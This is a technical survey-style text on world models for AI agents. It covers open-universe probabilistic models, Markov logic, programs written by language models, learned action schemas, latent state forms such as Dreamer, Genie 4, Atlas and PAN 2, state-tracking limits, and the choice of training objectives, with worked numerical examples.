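Nimar Arora, Russell and Erik Sudderth built an open-universe model, NET-VISA, for monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Monitoring requires finding every seismic event on Earth above a minimum magnitude. Nobody can list these events in advance, and 90% of the signals that monitoring stations extract from their data are false alarms.

The model begins with a number statement for seismic events and gives each event a time, magnitude, depth and location. Natural events follow the historical pattern of earthquakes, while man-made ones are equally likely anywhere. Each station detects each type of seismic wave from an event at most once, and the probability of detection depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance from the station. Each station also has its own rate of false alarms. Given all the detections, NET-VISA searches for the most probable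 history of events.

In 2009, the UN's automated system missed 27.4% of 27,294 events with magnitudes between 3 and 4 (about 7,500), while Russell reports that NET-VISA missed 11.1% (about 3,000). Comparisons with dense regional sensor networks showed that NET-VISA also found up to 50% more real events than the UN's expert analysts listed in their final bulletins. For North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013, NET-VISA estimated a location 0.75 km from the tunnel entrance.

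Many of the probabilities came from training data, but people wrote the geophysics into the model and designed a special algorithm for the search. The model's success therefore shows what open-universe models can do when experts already know which kinds of objects and causes to include.

### Weighted rules and irrelevant objects

Markov logic combines first-order logic and probability in a different way, by giving each formula a weight. Domingos and Lowd (2019), in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, define the probability of a world x as

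P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x)),

where wᵢ is the weight of formula i, nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in which the formula holds, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A world that breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. Suppose the only formula is "an empty kettle overheats", with weight w, and there is one kettle. If it is empty, it overheats with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 0.88 for w = 2 and approaches certainty as w grows. The formulas may contradict each other, and the designer doesn't have to decide which facts cause which. This is convenient for a social network, for example, where friends influence each other's habits.

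Russell argues that weights learned with one number of objects do not carry over to a different number, and that adding irrelevant objects can change a prediction by an arbitrary amount. For example, suppose the only formula is "if the alarm at house h sounds, there is an earthquake", with a weight of 1.1. Each house where the formula holds then makes a world about three times as probable. With no houses, the probability of an earthquake is 50%.

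Under this formula, adding a house whose alarm nobody has checked makes an earthquake more probable. If there is an earthquake, the formula holds whether or not the alarm sounds, so the house contributes 3 + 3 = 6. Without an earthquake, the formula holds only if the alarm is silent, so the house contributes 3 + 1 = 4. Each unchecked house therefore multiplies the odds of an earthquake by 1.5, and ten of them raise its probability to 98%. In the BLOG model, the probabilities that an unchecked alarm sounds or stays silent add up to 1 whether or not there is an earthquake, so extra unchecked houses do not affect the probability of an earthquake.

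Domingos and Lowd reply that Markov logic can also normalise its weights locally, as Bayesian networks do. This avoids the problem Russell raised. They add that even the usual version is robust in practice, because the number of relations per object varies much less than the number of objects, and because the contributions of irrelevant objects cancel out. This practical defence is weaker, because nothing cancels in the example above, where every house has a link to the earthquake. Markov logic also normally assumes a closed universe, although Domingos and Lowd note that extensions exist.

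### Programs that language models write

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that makes random choices, so it defines a probability distribution over its possible runs. In Russell's example, a program rolls three dice. If we keep only the runs in which the dice add up to 13, we can compute the probability that the second die is even. There are 21 such runs, all equally likely, and the second die is even in 12 of them, so the probability is 4/7. Since a program can create new objects as it runs, probabilistic programs can also describe an open universe.

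In 2015, Russell wrote that little was known about how to make learning new predicates and dependencies, as opposed to probabilities, computationally feasible. Language models have since made this easier because they can propose plausible code. An early example is the agent in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), which acts in an environment and has a language model write a Python program to explain what happened. A repair procedure revises the program when its predictions fail. The program must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it can find a way to obtain a reward. If the plan fails, the attempt provides evidence for the next revision. This works well in a simulated puzzle, where failed attempts do no damage.

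Tang and colleagues tested the agent on grid-based games and task planning. It needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that consult a language model at every step. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the language model builds the simulation but does not have to run it. Building it can still take a lot of computation, because the agent may have to write and test many versions. The researchers chose environments that present their states as symbols, so the program never had to interpret an image.

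When a game has written rules, a language model can translate them into a program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Lehrach and colleagues in which the program is a Python simulator. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves in more depth than others, then chooses moves by running the simulator. A person has to supply the rules, so the method suits board games better than settings without written rules, such as kitchens. Another method, GIF-MCTS, learns from recorded experience instead. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a language model edits the program while a search selects the versions that best explain the recordings. Language models can also help when some states are hidden. *Code World Model* (2026) cites work by Curtis and colleagues that uses one to write probabilistic programs for POMDPs.

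A single program becomes difficult to find as the environment grows more complex. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore combine hundreds of small programs, which they call experts. One might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2. The combined prediction for the next observation o is

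p(o | history) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(o | history)^θᵢ,

where pᵢ is the prediction of expert i and θᵢ is its weight. An expert assigns equal probability to all values of anything it does not cover, so it has no influence there.

Suppose the player presses "left" against a wall, and the possible velocities are −2, 0 and 2. One expert gives −2 a probability of 0.9 and has weight 1. Another gives 0 a probability of 0.9 and has weight 2. Each splits its remaining 0.1 equally between the other two velocities. The combined model then predicts a velocity of 0 with probability 0.94.

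*PoE-World* learns from a demonstration lasting less than a minute. A language model reads short stretches of it and writes experts, an optimiser fits their weights, and the system deletes experts with low weights. The system repeats these steps as the agent collects more experience. It also learns hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested *PoE-World* on two Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must avoid hazards to collect a key, it was the only method to score. A standard reinforcement-learning method had no points after 20 million steps. *WorldCoder* wrote fewer than 100 lines of code for this game, which let the player fly and fire bullets that the game does not contain, while *PoE-World* wrote over 4,000 lines that captured how platforms and ladders restrict movement. In Pong, which is played to 21 points, *PoE-World*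 lost by an average of 12 points and *WorldCoder* by 17, while reinforcement learning won by 17 after 20 million steps.

In Montezuma's Revenge, single-step predictions were 31% accurate with the hard constraints and 30% accurate without them, but planning succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts with the constraints and 2 of 9 without. A planner needs predictions to remain possible over long sequences, and average single-step accuracy can fail to measure this.

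### Processes that continue without the agent

Many planning languages assume that only the agent's actions change the world, and that they do so instantly. A kettle breaks both assumptions, since it heats water for minutes while the robot does something else. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *EXOPREDICATOR*, represent such changes as causal processes. For a kettle k, a process could have these parts:

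- Starting condition: k is on and holds water.
- Continuing condition: k stays on.
- Effect: the water in k is boiling.
- Delay: a probability distribution over the time until the effect.
- Strength W: a number that determines how likely the effect is once the delay has passed.

Facts otherwise tend to persist, with strength W_F. If a single process is due to change a fact, the change happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(W_F − W)). The planner can skip from one change to the next, so it can plan to start the kettle and chop vegetables without simulating every second.

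The system begins with one or two demonstrations and then practises. It divides its experience into clips that each end when some fact changes, and groups the clips by which facts changed. For each group, a language model proposes possible conditions, and a Bayesian score favours those that are short and fit the data. Without these suggestions, a single process could have up to 2⁵⁰ possibilities. The language model also proposes new predicates, written as short Python functions that query a vision-language model about the camera image. A search adds the useful predicates one at a time.

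Liang and colleagues ran the system in five simulated tabletop environments, each with 50 test tasks that had more objects and harder goals than the training tasks. After at most three rounds of practice, the system solved nearly all the tasks in three environments and over 80% in the other two. A hierarchical reinforcement-learning method did poorly even with 1,000 times as much experience. Delays were essential. A hand-written model with the right predicates and processes, but the same delay for every process, solved almost nothing. People had supplied the robot's basic skills, such as picking up and placing objects, along with the skills' effects, some initial predicates and a system that tracked objects.

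### Learning action rules from recordings

Classical planning uses a more restricted language, STRIPS, in which a state is a set of true facts. An action schema lists the facts an action requires, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Applying the action to state s gives

s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add.

A schema for moving a cup onto a shelf works for any number of cups and shelves. Experts used to write schemas by hand, but two systems from 2026 learn them from recordings.

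*Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter, Gebler and Geffner, 2026) presents DIAS, which learns the rules of actions from each action's name and the complete state before and after it. The name "move", for example, doesn't specify which objects took part, so DIAS must infer them. A neural network selects the objects, while other parameters hold the probability that each fact about them is a requirement or an effect of the action. DIAS adjusts the network and these parameters by gradient descent until it predicts the next state correctly, then turns the probabilities into definite rules.

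Reiter and colleagues ran DIAS ten times on each of 14 standard planning domains. They considered a domain learned if the rules gave exactly the right next states on sampled states from three larger problems. DIAS learned nine domains in every run and three others in some runs. It never learned two versions of a satellite domain. In the original version, some actions often change nothing, so the recordings cannot rule out certain false requirements. A logic-based method, which relies on the same information, learned six of the 13 domains its developers tested it on. People still had to give DIAS the full list of predicates and their values in every state.

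Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, show that a learner can also invent the predicates. Their algorithm SIFT+ takes only sequences of actions as input, such as pick(cup), drop(), pick(plate), drop(). It might propose a hidden fact that pick(o) makes true of object o, that drop() makes false, and that can be true of only one object at a time. It keeps this fact only if no sequence contains a second pick before a drop. People would call the fact "holding", and it identifies the object that each drop() puts down, which drop() itself doesn't specify.

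SIFT+ learned all 14 domains in the experiments from recordings that named, on average, 55% of the objects a full STRIPS recording would include. In each domain, the learned rules correctly classified 24 valid and 24 invalid action sequences from a new problem. A related algorithm, SYNTH+, learned three more domain versions by also observing some of the predicates. Gösgens and colleagues prove that suitable recordings exist for any domain that meets certain conditions. One condition is that every reachable state has a route back, although SIFT+ also learned Sokoban, where a box can get permanently stuck. The recordings contained no errors and indicated when different sequences led to the same state. People chose which objects to leave out so that the algorithm could infer them.

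### Signs of a poor choice

If the same action in the same recorded state leads to different results, and neither chance nor a sensor error explains them, the language is probably missing a predicate. A probabilistic model can hide this problem by treating the different results as chance. For example, the towel robot's average slip risk of 6% hid the difference between wet and dry floors.

Learned rules can also be incomplete even when the predicates they need exist. In Liang and colleagues' water-boiling environment, water spills from a running tap if there is no jug under it or if the jug is already full. The system learned only the first condition. Its search makes this mistake likely, because both spills change the same fact, and the system looks for one set of conditions to explain each group of similar changes. A designer can check for such gaps by listing the known ways each harmful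 event can happen and testing the model on each.

A language of objects, relations and programs may also be a poor choice when perception is brittle. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to modify their object detector by hand for each game, which made it impractical to test all the Atari games. Reiter and colleagues measured the effect of errors by reversing randomly chosen facts in DIAS's training data. With an average of one wrong fact per transition, DIAS no longer learned five domains exactly in any of five runs, though it had learned four of them exactly in every run on clean data. If interpreting camera images regularly produces such errors, a model that represents uncertainty about its observations may be a better choice than exact rules.

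Finally, some learned rules hold only in the recordings. In one run on a logistics domain, DIAS learned that unloading a package requires a second location in the city that is not an airport. Every city in the training problem happened to have one, so the rule predicted all the training data correctly but failed on problems with different maps. DIAS is prone to such errors because it adds every requirement that the data allow. Over all the domains, it learned an average of 915 requirements that some changeable fact be false, compared with 8 in the original rules. Most were harmless, but the harmful ones could be found only by testing on problems with different numbers and arrangements of objects.

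## Choosing a form for a learned state

Many designers let a neural network learn a latent state directly from camera images to avoid errors in turning the images into symbols. They still choose how many numbers the state has, whether these are continuous or discrete, and whether each describes a place, an object or the whole scene. The table lists six common forms of learned state.

| Form | How a network computes it | What it expresses easily | What it tends to lose | Typical use |
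|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous vector | An encoder compresses the whole image into one list of numbers | Positions, angles, speeds | Small objects; a changing number of objects | Fast control of simple robots |
| Discrete codes | The encoder picks one value for each of several variables | Distinct alternatives, such as open or shut | Fine differences | Agents that practise inside a model |
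| Grid of image features | The encoder outputs one vector for each patch of the image | Where things are in the view | Which patches form one object; anything out of view | Planning for robot arms |
| Object slots | Several vectors divide the patches among themselves | Separate objects and their interactions | Liquids, backgrounds, surplus objects | Scenes with a few solid objects |
| Explicit 3D geometry | The system estimates depth and camera positions | Size, distance, what blocks the view | Weight, temperature, hidden contents | Simulators, mapping |
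| Video tokens or frames | A network compresses each frame into many tokens and keeps the recent ones | Almost anything a camera can see | Whatever has left the window | Interactive video, agent training |

### One vector or a grid

A single vector works well when a few quantities describe the situation, such as the two angles and two speeds of an arm with two joints. In a kitchen, each number in the vector has to mix information about many objects, and an encoder may leave out a small mug because it hardly affects the average error.

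A grid has a separate vector for each patch of an image, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels split into patches of 14 × 14 pixels becomes 256 vectors. DINO-WM, a world model from 2024, takes its grid from DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on unlabelled photographs. DINO-WM succeeded far more often at pushing a block into position with the grid than with the same encoder's single summary vector.

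A single vector can still compete if the system trains its encoder for the task. Yuan and colleagues collected published results for DINO-WM and LeWM, which learns one compact vector per image. DINO-WM did better at moving a cube (86% against 74%) and at travelling between two rooms (100% against 87%). LeWM did better at pushing a T-shaped block (96% against 74%) and at moving a two-jointed arm (86% against 79%). These results come from separate experiments and the encoders differ, so the form of the state may not explain the gaps.

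### Object slots

Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced the usual way of computing slots in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). The method starts with several random vectors, the slots, and a grid of image features. It then repeats three steps:

1. Score how well each patch matches each slot.
2. Turn the scores for each patch into shares that add up to 1 across the slots. A patch that scores 2 with one slot and 0 with another gives them shares of 0.88 and 0.12.
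3. Update each slot with the weighted average of the patches it received.

Because a patch's shares add up to 1, a slot can take a larger share of a patch only if other slots take less. After a few rounds, each slot often covers one object. A transition model can then apply the same learned rule to every pair of slots, much as a first-order rule applies to every kettle. C-JEPA, a slot-based model from 2026, needs about 1% as many features as a patch-based model. It solved 89% of the block-pushing tasks in the results that Yuan and colleagues collected.

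Slots suit solid objects with clear edges. Spilled oil has no fixed shape, so it may end up split across several slots or merged with the floor. If there are more objects than slots, some objects must share a slot. The designer can add slots after training, but unlike an open-universe model, the network does not represent uncertainty about how many objects exist. Slots can also swap objects from one frame to the next, so a model may confuse a full kettle with an empty one.

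### Dreamer's recurrent state

Dreamer is a series of agents that practise inside a learned world model. In its first three versions, the state has two parts: a vector hₜ, which serves as memory, and a smaller part zₜ, which describes the present moment. At each step the model computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

and then draws zₜ from one of two distributions:

- q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ), if there is a new observation;
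- p(zₜ | hₜ), if there is none, as in a rollout.

Training brings the predictions of p close to the outputs of q, so the model can continue without images. Other networks predict rewards and images from both hₜ and zₜ.

Danijar Hafner's team described Dreamer 2 in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). Its zₜ consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. One variable carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so the whole code carries at most

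32 × 5 = 160 bits per step.

A learned state made of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values, holds at most 32 × 5 = 160 bits. A colour frame of 64 × 64 pixels, with three 8-bit channels, has 64 × 64 × 3 × 8 = 98,304 bits, about 614 times as many. In the published version of Dreamer 3, the number of values per variable depends on the size of the model. The model with 200 million parameters uses 64, which raises the maximum to 192 bits.

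The code can be this small because neighbouring pixels and successive frames are similar, and because zₜ only has to carry what hₜ does not already predict. But the memory gets all its information about the images through the code, so if 200 unrelated yes-or-no facts about a kitchen changed at once, Dreamer 2 could not record them all in one step.

The recurrent vector hₜ can store information that is missing from the current image. In Dreamer 2's Atari version, it has 600 continuous numbers. Suppose a robot lifts a kettle, measures that it is heavy, and turns towards the sink. The next images don't show the kettle, so zₜ alone would lose the measurement, but hₜ can keep it. The function f is a gated recurrent unit, a network layer that calculates how much of each old number to replace. After 100 steps, 37% of a number's original value remains if the unit replaces 1% at each step, and 90%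 remains if it replaces 0.1%.

The vector also serves roughly as a belief state. After one "heavy" reading, a well-trained p would assign a total probability of about 0.82 to the codes for an image of water when the robot opens the lid. Each rollout samples one code, so about 82 rollouts in 100 would contain water.

### Keeping possible futures apart

Discrete codes are useful when the future has several distinct possible outcomes. Suppose a cup is equally likely to fall into the sink or onto the floor. The first Dreamer modeled each number in zₜ with a Gaussian, or bell curve. If −1 stands for the sink and +1 for the floor, the Gaussian that best fits both outcomes has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its most probable value is 0, which matches neither outcome, and 38% of its samples lie within 0.5 of that value. The decoder may turn those samples into blurry images. A discrete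 variable can give "sink" and "floor" a probability of 0.5 each, with no values in between.

Dreamer 2 scored higher with discrete codes than with Gaussians on 42 of 55 Atari games and lower on 8. Hafner's team suggested several reasons but did not know which was right. A Gaussian can in principle represent separate outcomes too, since a decoder could learn to draw every negative number as the sink and every positive number as the floor.

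Codes can still produce impossible mixtures, because Dreamer samples the 32 variables independently once it has computed hₜ. If one variable records where the cup is and another records where the broken pieces are, half the samples will put them in different places. The encoder can prevent this by recording both in one variable, but then the two facts have to share its 32 values.

### Dreamer 4's window of frames

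*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) replaced the codes and the recurrent vector. Its model, Dreamer 4, represents each frame of the video game Minecraft with 256 tokens, each a short list of continuous numbers. A transformer, a network in which each token can draw information from others, predicts the next frame's tokens from the recent frames and actions, starting with random noise and refining it in four passes. Different noise can lead to different futures. Because the network refines all of a frame's tokens together, the cup and its broken pieces can end up in the same place.

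Dreamer 4's memory is a window of 192 frames. At 20 frames per second, that is 9.6 seconds and 49,152 image tokens. Hafner and colleagues asked a human player to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall, inside several learned models of Minecraft:

| Model | Window | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 s | 14 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 1.6 s | 5 of 16 |
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 s | 0 of 16 |

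In Oasis, large structures that nobody had built appeared after the player placed a few blocks. The models differ in more than their windows, so the table does not isolate the effect of memory. In Dreamer 4, items in the player's inventory sometimes became unclear or changed. If the player looks away from a wall for ten seconds, the window no longer contains any record of what the wall looked like.

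People take about 20 minutes to find a diamond in Minecraft, which is 125 times as long as Dreamer 4's memory window. An agent that had practised only inside Dreamer 4 still found one in 0.7% of hour-long games. A short memory was enough because the real game kept track of the world and the inventory, and a fixed sequence of prompts supplied the next item to look for. A household robot would need a similar record of its surroundings and its progress through a task.

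Designers can use tokens to represent each frame in more detail or to keep more frames in memory. Raising the number per frame from 64 to 256 reduced a standard measure of video error from 91 to 57, but lowered the speed from 28.9 to 21.4 frames per second. For videos of robots, Hafner and colleagues used 512 tokens per frame and halved the context window to 96 frames. A later update of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Dreamer 4 as expressive enough to train policies without mixing in real experience, but slower to sample from than earlier versions of Dreamer.

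Other developers use video models as a base for more specialised ones. NVIDIA, for example, adapts the 2- and 14-billion-parameter versions of its *Cosmos Predict2.5* to robots and self-driving cars through further training.

### Genie 4

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, according to 科技日报. It generates a scene from text or an image, which the user can then move through and change with further text. Google DeepMind explains in *Genie 4* that other models from its Gemini family help keep the simulation coherent. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, divides a complex prompt into steps. It then monitors the scene and adjusts the steps if the user intervenes (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

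Google DeepMind puts the limit at around a minute of continuous interaction, while Gangwar reports that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3. The developer's figure is safer for planning, especially as the company warns that objects can change or drift in longer simulations, after several complex edits or when the user moves around. Some rival systems, including the one described in Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), set no limit on session length, but a model can generate video indefinitely without retaining information about how it began.

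Google DeepMind has not disclosed Genie 4's full architecture, as the journalist Zheng Jiamei (2026) points out in Leiphone's *拉爆游戏引擎？* ("Blowing Up the Game Engine?"). Zheng describes two possible designs. Visual tokens could hold information about objects implicitly, which suits complex scenes but does not ensure that objects persist. Alternatively, a separate record could list objects and events, but the system would have to keep it consistent with the images.

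Zheng also identifies a risk in steering a world model with text. In one of Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini 4 Argon plans a robot's task and sends each step to Genie 4 as a caption. If a caption describes success, Genie 4 may generate success whatever the robot does. Zheng's example is a robot arm that releases liquid from a pipette. If the liquid reaches the right container even when the arm is misaligned, an agent that practises in the simulation cannot learn that alignment matters.

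In a POMDP, the action a in T(s, a, s′) should contain only what the robot does. The caption "the robot crosses the floor safely" also contains part of the result s′, so a model given this caption as the action predicts only successful crossings. For the oil-carrying robot on a wet floor, it would put the probability of slipping at 0 instead of 0.3.

### Geometry and Atlas

A system that estimates the distance to each surface can store the surfaces in three dimensions and calculate new views. In a simple camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, a cup 0.1 metres wide appears 500 × 0.1 / 2 = 25 pixels wide from 2 metres away, and 50 pixels wide from 1 metre. The system can calculate both views from one stored width, and the cup stays in the model when the camera turns away.

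A representation of surfaces doesn't include the water in a closed kettle or the weight of a pan, so a designer has to add these separately. Some systems combine geometry or physics with a learned generator. In Fysiverse, which Zhang Lihua's team in Shanghai released in July 2026, a physics engine calculates what happens and a generative model then produces the images, according to 科技日报.

World Labs' *Atlas*, announced on 1 September 2026, lies between geometry and video. It is a transformer that generates images and video, but it gives every input image a position in 3D space. World Labs calls the result a spatial context. The user specifies the exact position and angle of the camera, and Atlas generates the view from there. It can produce up to a minute of 1440p video and can also output explicit 3D models.

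The positions help Atlas keep a scene consistent along different camera paths. Accuracy depends on which parts of the scene the input images cover. World Labs demonstrates this by having Atlas generate an aerial view of a country house from photographs taken on the ground. With one photograph, the garden is accurate and Atlas invents the rest. A second photograph corrects the cottage, and a third corrects the main house. A film-maker may welcome an invented house, but a delivery drone's planner would need a record of which walls come from photographs.

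Position alone is not enough when objects move. A photograph of a kettle on its stand becomes misleading once someone carries the kettle away, so the model also needs information about when the camera took each image and which later events made it out of date. Atlas can take video as input and model changes over time, but its spatial context is most clearly useful for static scenes.

### PAN 2's written state

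The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released PAN 2 in November 2026. When it introduced the first PAN a year earlier, MBZUAI (2025) argued that most video generators predict frames without maintaining a persistent state of the world.

PAN 2 divides the state into words and images. A language model first predicts what happens next as a structured description with times (Xing, 2026, *PAN 2*). A second model, trained on video, then predicts what this looks like. The description lists events, camera movements and each participant's actions, according to *L'IFM de MBZUAI publie PAN 2, un modèle de monde ouvert* (2026), an article by Le Fil IA, a French news site written by AI agents. A clip lasts up to 20 seconds.

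A written state can include facts that no frame shows, such as "the kettle is empty". It is poor at recording the exact shape of a towel or the force of a grip, so the visual half matters too. In Xing's tests, PAN 2 completed 75.1% of individual steps and 34.0% of whole plans, the highest share among the systems compared. With either half removed, it completed no whole plans. The test does not show that every world model needs both halves, because PAN 2's designers built each half to rely on the other.

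Long plans fail more often because errors accumulate. If every step had the same independent chance of success, success rates of 75.1% per step and about 34% per plan would imply plans of just under four steps (0.751^3.8 ≈ 0.34). At 90% per step, PAN 2 would complete about 67% of such plans.

### Tracking swaps that leave no trace

Some changes are hard for a model to track even if it has seen all of them. Suppose five identical kettles stand in a row, only one holds water, and someone swaps pairs of them for several minutes. The row looks the same after every swap, so the model has to work out the water's position from the whole sequence, including the order of the swaps. If the water starts in position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. Making the same swaps in reverse order moves it to position 2.

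William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) why this is hard for two popular types of network. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. State-space models, such as Mamba, update a running state step by step, which looks like Dreamer's recurrence. But the updates in their common versions are so simple that a computer can combine any number of them in a fixed number of parallel stages.

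TC⁰ is a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can become deeper as the input grows. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no transformer or common state-space model with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through rearrangement sequences of every length. It is a conjecture that the classes differ, though most complexity theorists believed it when the result was published. The argument does not apply to three or four objects, because fixed-depth circuits can track those.

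Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of rearrangements. The transformers and state-space models needed more layers for longer sequences, whereas a simple recurrent network needed only one layer.

The theorem concerns sequences of unlimited length, so it may not apply to a model with a short window. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, finishing 192 swaps in eight rounds. Dreamer 4 connects different frames in only one layer out of four, so this method would need about 32 layers if each round used one such layer. Even a network with enough layers may not learn the method from video, and it would still lose the information about any swap that had left the window.

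### Architectures that can follow the swaps

The gated recurrent unit in the first three Dreamers can in principle track any number of swaps, because it recomputes the memory after each one. This slows training, since each update depends on the result of the previous one and a computer therefore cannot process all the steps of a long video at once.

Several newer designs keep the parallel training but allow richer updates. A state-space model like Mamba multiplies each number in its memory by its own factor, so it cannot exchange two numbers. DeltaNet, a related type of network, instead multiplies the memory by a matrix of the form

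I − βkkᵀ,

where I leaves everything unchanged, k is a vector of length 1 and β controls the size of the change. Take a memory of two numbers, (1, 0), where the 1 marks the kettle with water, and let k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the result is (0.5, 0.5), and the model no longer knows which kettle is full. With β = 2, the result is (0, 1), an exact swap.

The original DeltaNet kept β between 0 and 1. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues extended the range to 2 in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024). DeltaProduct, which Julien Siems and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies several of these matrices for each input. Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, so four matrices are enough, but the computation needed for the updates grows roughly in proportion to the number of matrices.

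In 2025, Bo Peng and colleagues released RWKV-7, a language-model architecture that uses a similar kind of update. They prove that a fixed number of its layers can track any process with finitely many states. *PaTH Attention* (2025), by Songlin Yang and colleagues, uses products of such matrices in transformers. These designs need more computation per step than multiplying each number by its own factor, and most of their tests involved text and artificial puzzles rather than video.

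Another solution is to write down the result after every swap, for example "the water is now in position 3". The next step needs only this note and one new swap, which a network with few layers can handle. A model like PAN 2 could put the note in its written state. However, the system has to generate text at every step, and an error in one note carries over to every later one. If each update were 99% reliable, the system would get through 200 swaps without a mistake only 13% of the time.

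## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

A network can have enough capacity to represent a fact and still fail to learn it. Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, so the network reliably preserves a distinction only if doing so lowers the loss.

Suppose a robot works at a cooker. Its camera captures a large screen playing a film and a small red light that comes on when the cooker overheats. The light is on in 1% of the training frames. Dreamer 2's 160-bit code could record the light with one bit, but whether it does depends on what the model is trained to predict. Designers mostly choose among four targets: the image, the reward, the next latent state and the action.

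### Reconstructing the image

In slightly simplified form, the first three versions of Dreamer minimise

−ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β KL(q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)).

The first two terms penalise errors in the reconstructed image and the predicted reward, and the last keeps the forecast p close to the encoder's output q. The image term is in effect a sum of squared errors over all pixels.

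Suppose the screen covers 1,600 pixels of a 64 × 64 image and the light covers 4, with brightness between 0 and 1. Without information about the film, a decoder can only output the screen's average brightness. If each screen pixel has a variance of 0.05, the expected squared error is 1,600 × 0.05 = 80. Each light pixel has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, so leaving out information about the light adds an error of only 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.04. Leaving out the film therefore adds about 2,000 times as much error as leaving out the light.

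A model with spare capacity will probably record both, because recording any visible detail reduces the loss a little. A model short of capacity will probably leave out the light first. Hauri, Buttaroni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* that reconstruction can favour details that matter only for redrawing the scene.

### Predicting reward and value

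MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, never redraws the image. It encodes the current observation, runs its transition model for several steps with the actions that the agent really took, and minimises

Σₖ [ℓ(r̂ₖ, rₖ) + ℓ(v̂ₖ, vₖ) + ℓ(p̂ₖ, πₖ)].

Here ℓ measures the error in the predicted reward r̂, value v̂ (the total reward still to come) and move probabilities p̂, which should match the result π of a tree search. TD-MPC2, a system for controlling robots, combines reward and value errors with the error in predicting the next latent state.

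The film never affects the reward, so dropping it doesn't increase this loss. If ignoring a lit warning light loses 10 points, forgetting the light adds about 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² ≈ 1 to the squared error in value. But if overheating never reduced the reward during training, forgetting the light adds nothing. A model trained for value equivalence may therefore lack information it needs when goals change. Hauri and colleagues contrast such models with rats in experiments by the psychologist Edward Tolman. The rats explored a maze without reward, and as soon as food appeared they behaved as if they had a map.

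### Predicting the next latent state

In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). With an encoder E and a transition model P, called the predictor, the loss is

‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖², with zₜ = E(oₜ) and zₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ₊₁).

The model never has to produce an image. According to the survey *World Models*, it typically predicts 32 to 256 numbers, whereas a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288.

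Recording the film increases this loss whenever the film cuts to a new scene, because the model cannot predict the new picture. Recording a light that rarely changes adds almost nothing to the loss. Latent prediction therefore favors recording the light over the film, the reverse of reconstruction. But leaving the light out does not increase the loss either, so whether it is recorded depends on what else competes for the space. For example, if the screen repeats one short advertisement, the model can predict that too, and the advertisement could take the space instead.

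### Predicting the action between two states

An inverse-dynamics model I receives two successive latent states and estimates the action that led from one to the other. Its loss is

‖I(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖².

The film contains no information about the robot's actions, so the encoder can drop it, although the loss does not penalise keeping it. If the robot can press a switch that turns off the light, the light helps identify that action, but the position of the robot's arm may already show the press, which would make the light redundant.

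In 2022, Vlad Sobal and colleagues compared latent prediction with inverse dynamics on videos of three dots. One dot stood still, one followed the agent's actions and one moved at random. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate network could recover the still dot's position from the latent-prediction model with an error of 0.066, but did no better than chance (0.235) on the other two dots. With inverse dynamics, the error was 0.035 for the controlled dot but 0.272 for the still one. A warning light that a robot cannot affect resembles the still dot, so a model trained only with inverse dynamics may fail to represent it.

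### Collapse, and ways to prevent it

Latent prediction has a trivial solution. If the encoder outputs the same vector for every image, the predictor can output that vector too, and the error is zero. The state then contains nothing about the film, the light or the robot. Even a partial collapse lowers the error. Dividing every latent by 10 divides the squared error by 100, although the model has learned nothing.

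One way to avoid collapse is to freeze a pretrained encoder and train only the predictor, as DINO-WM does (*stable-worldmodel*, 2026). However, the predictor cannot recover details that the encoder leaves out.

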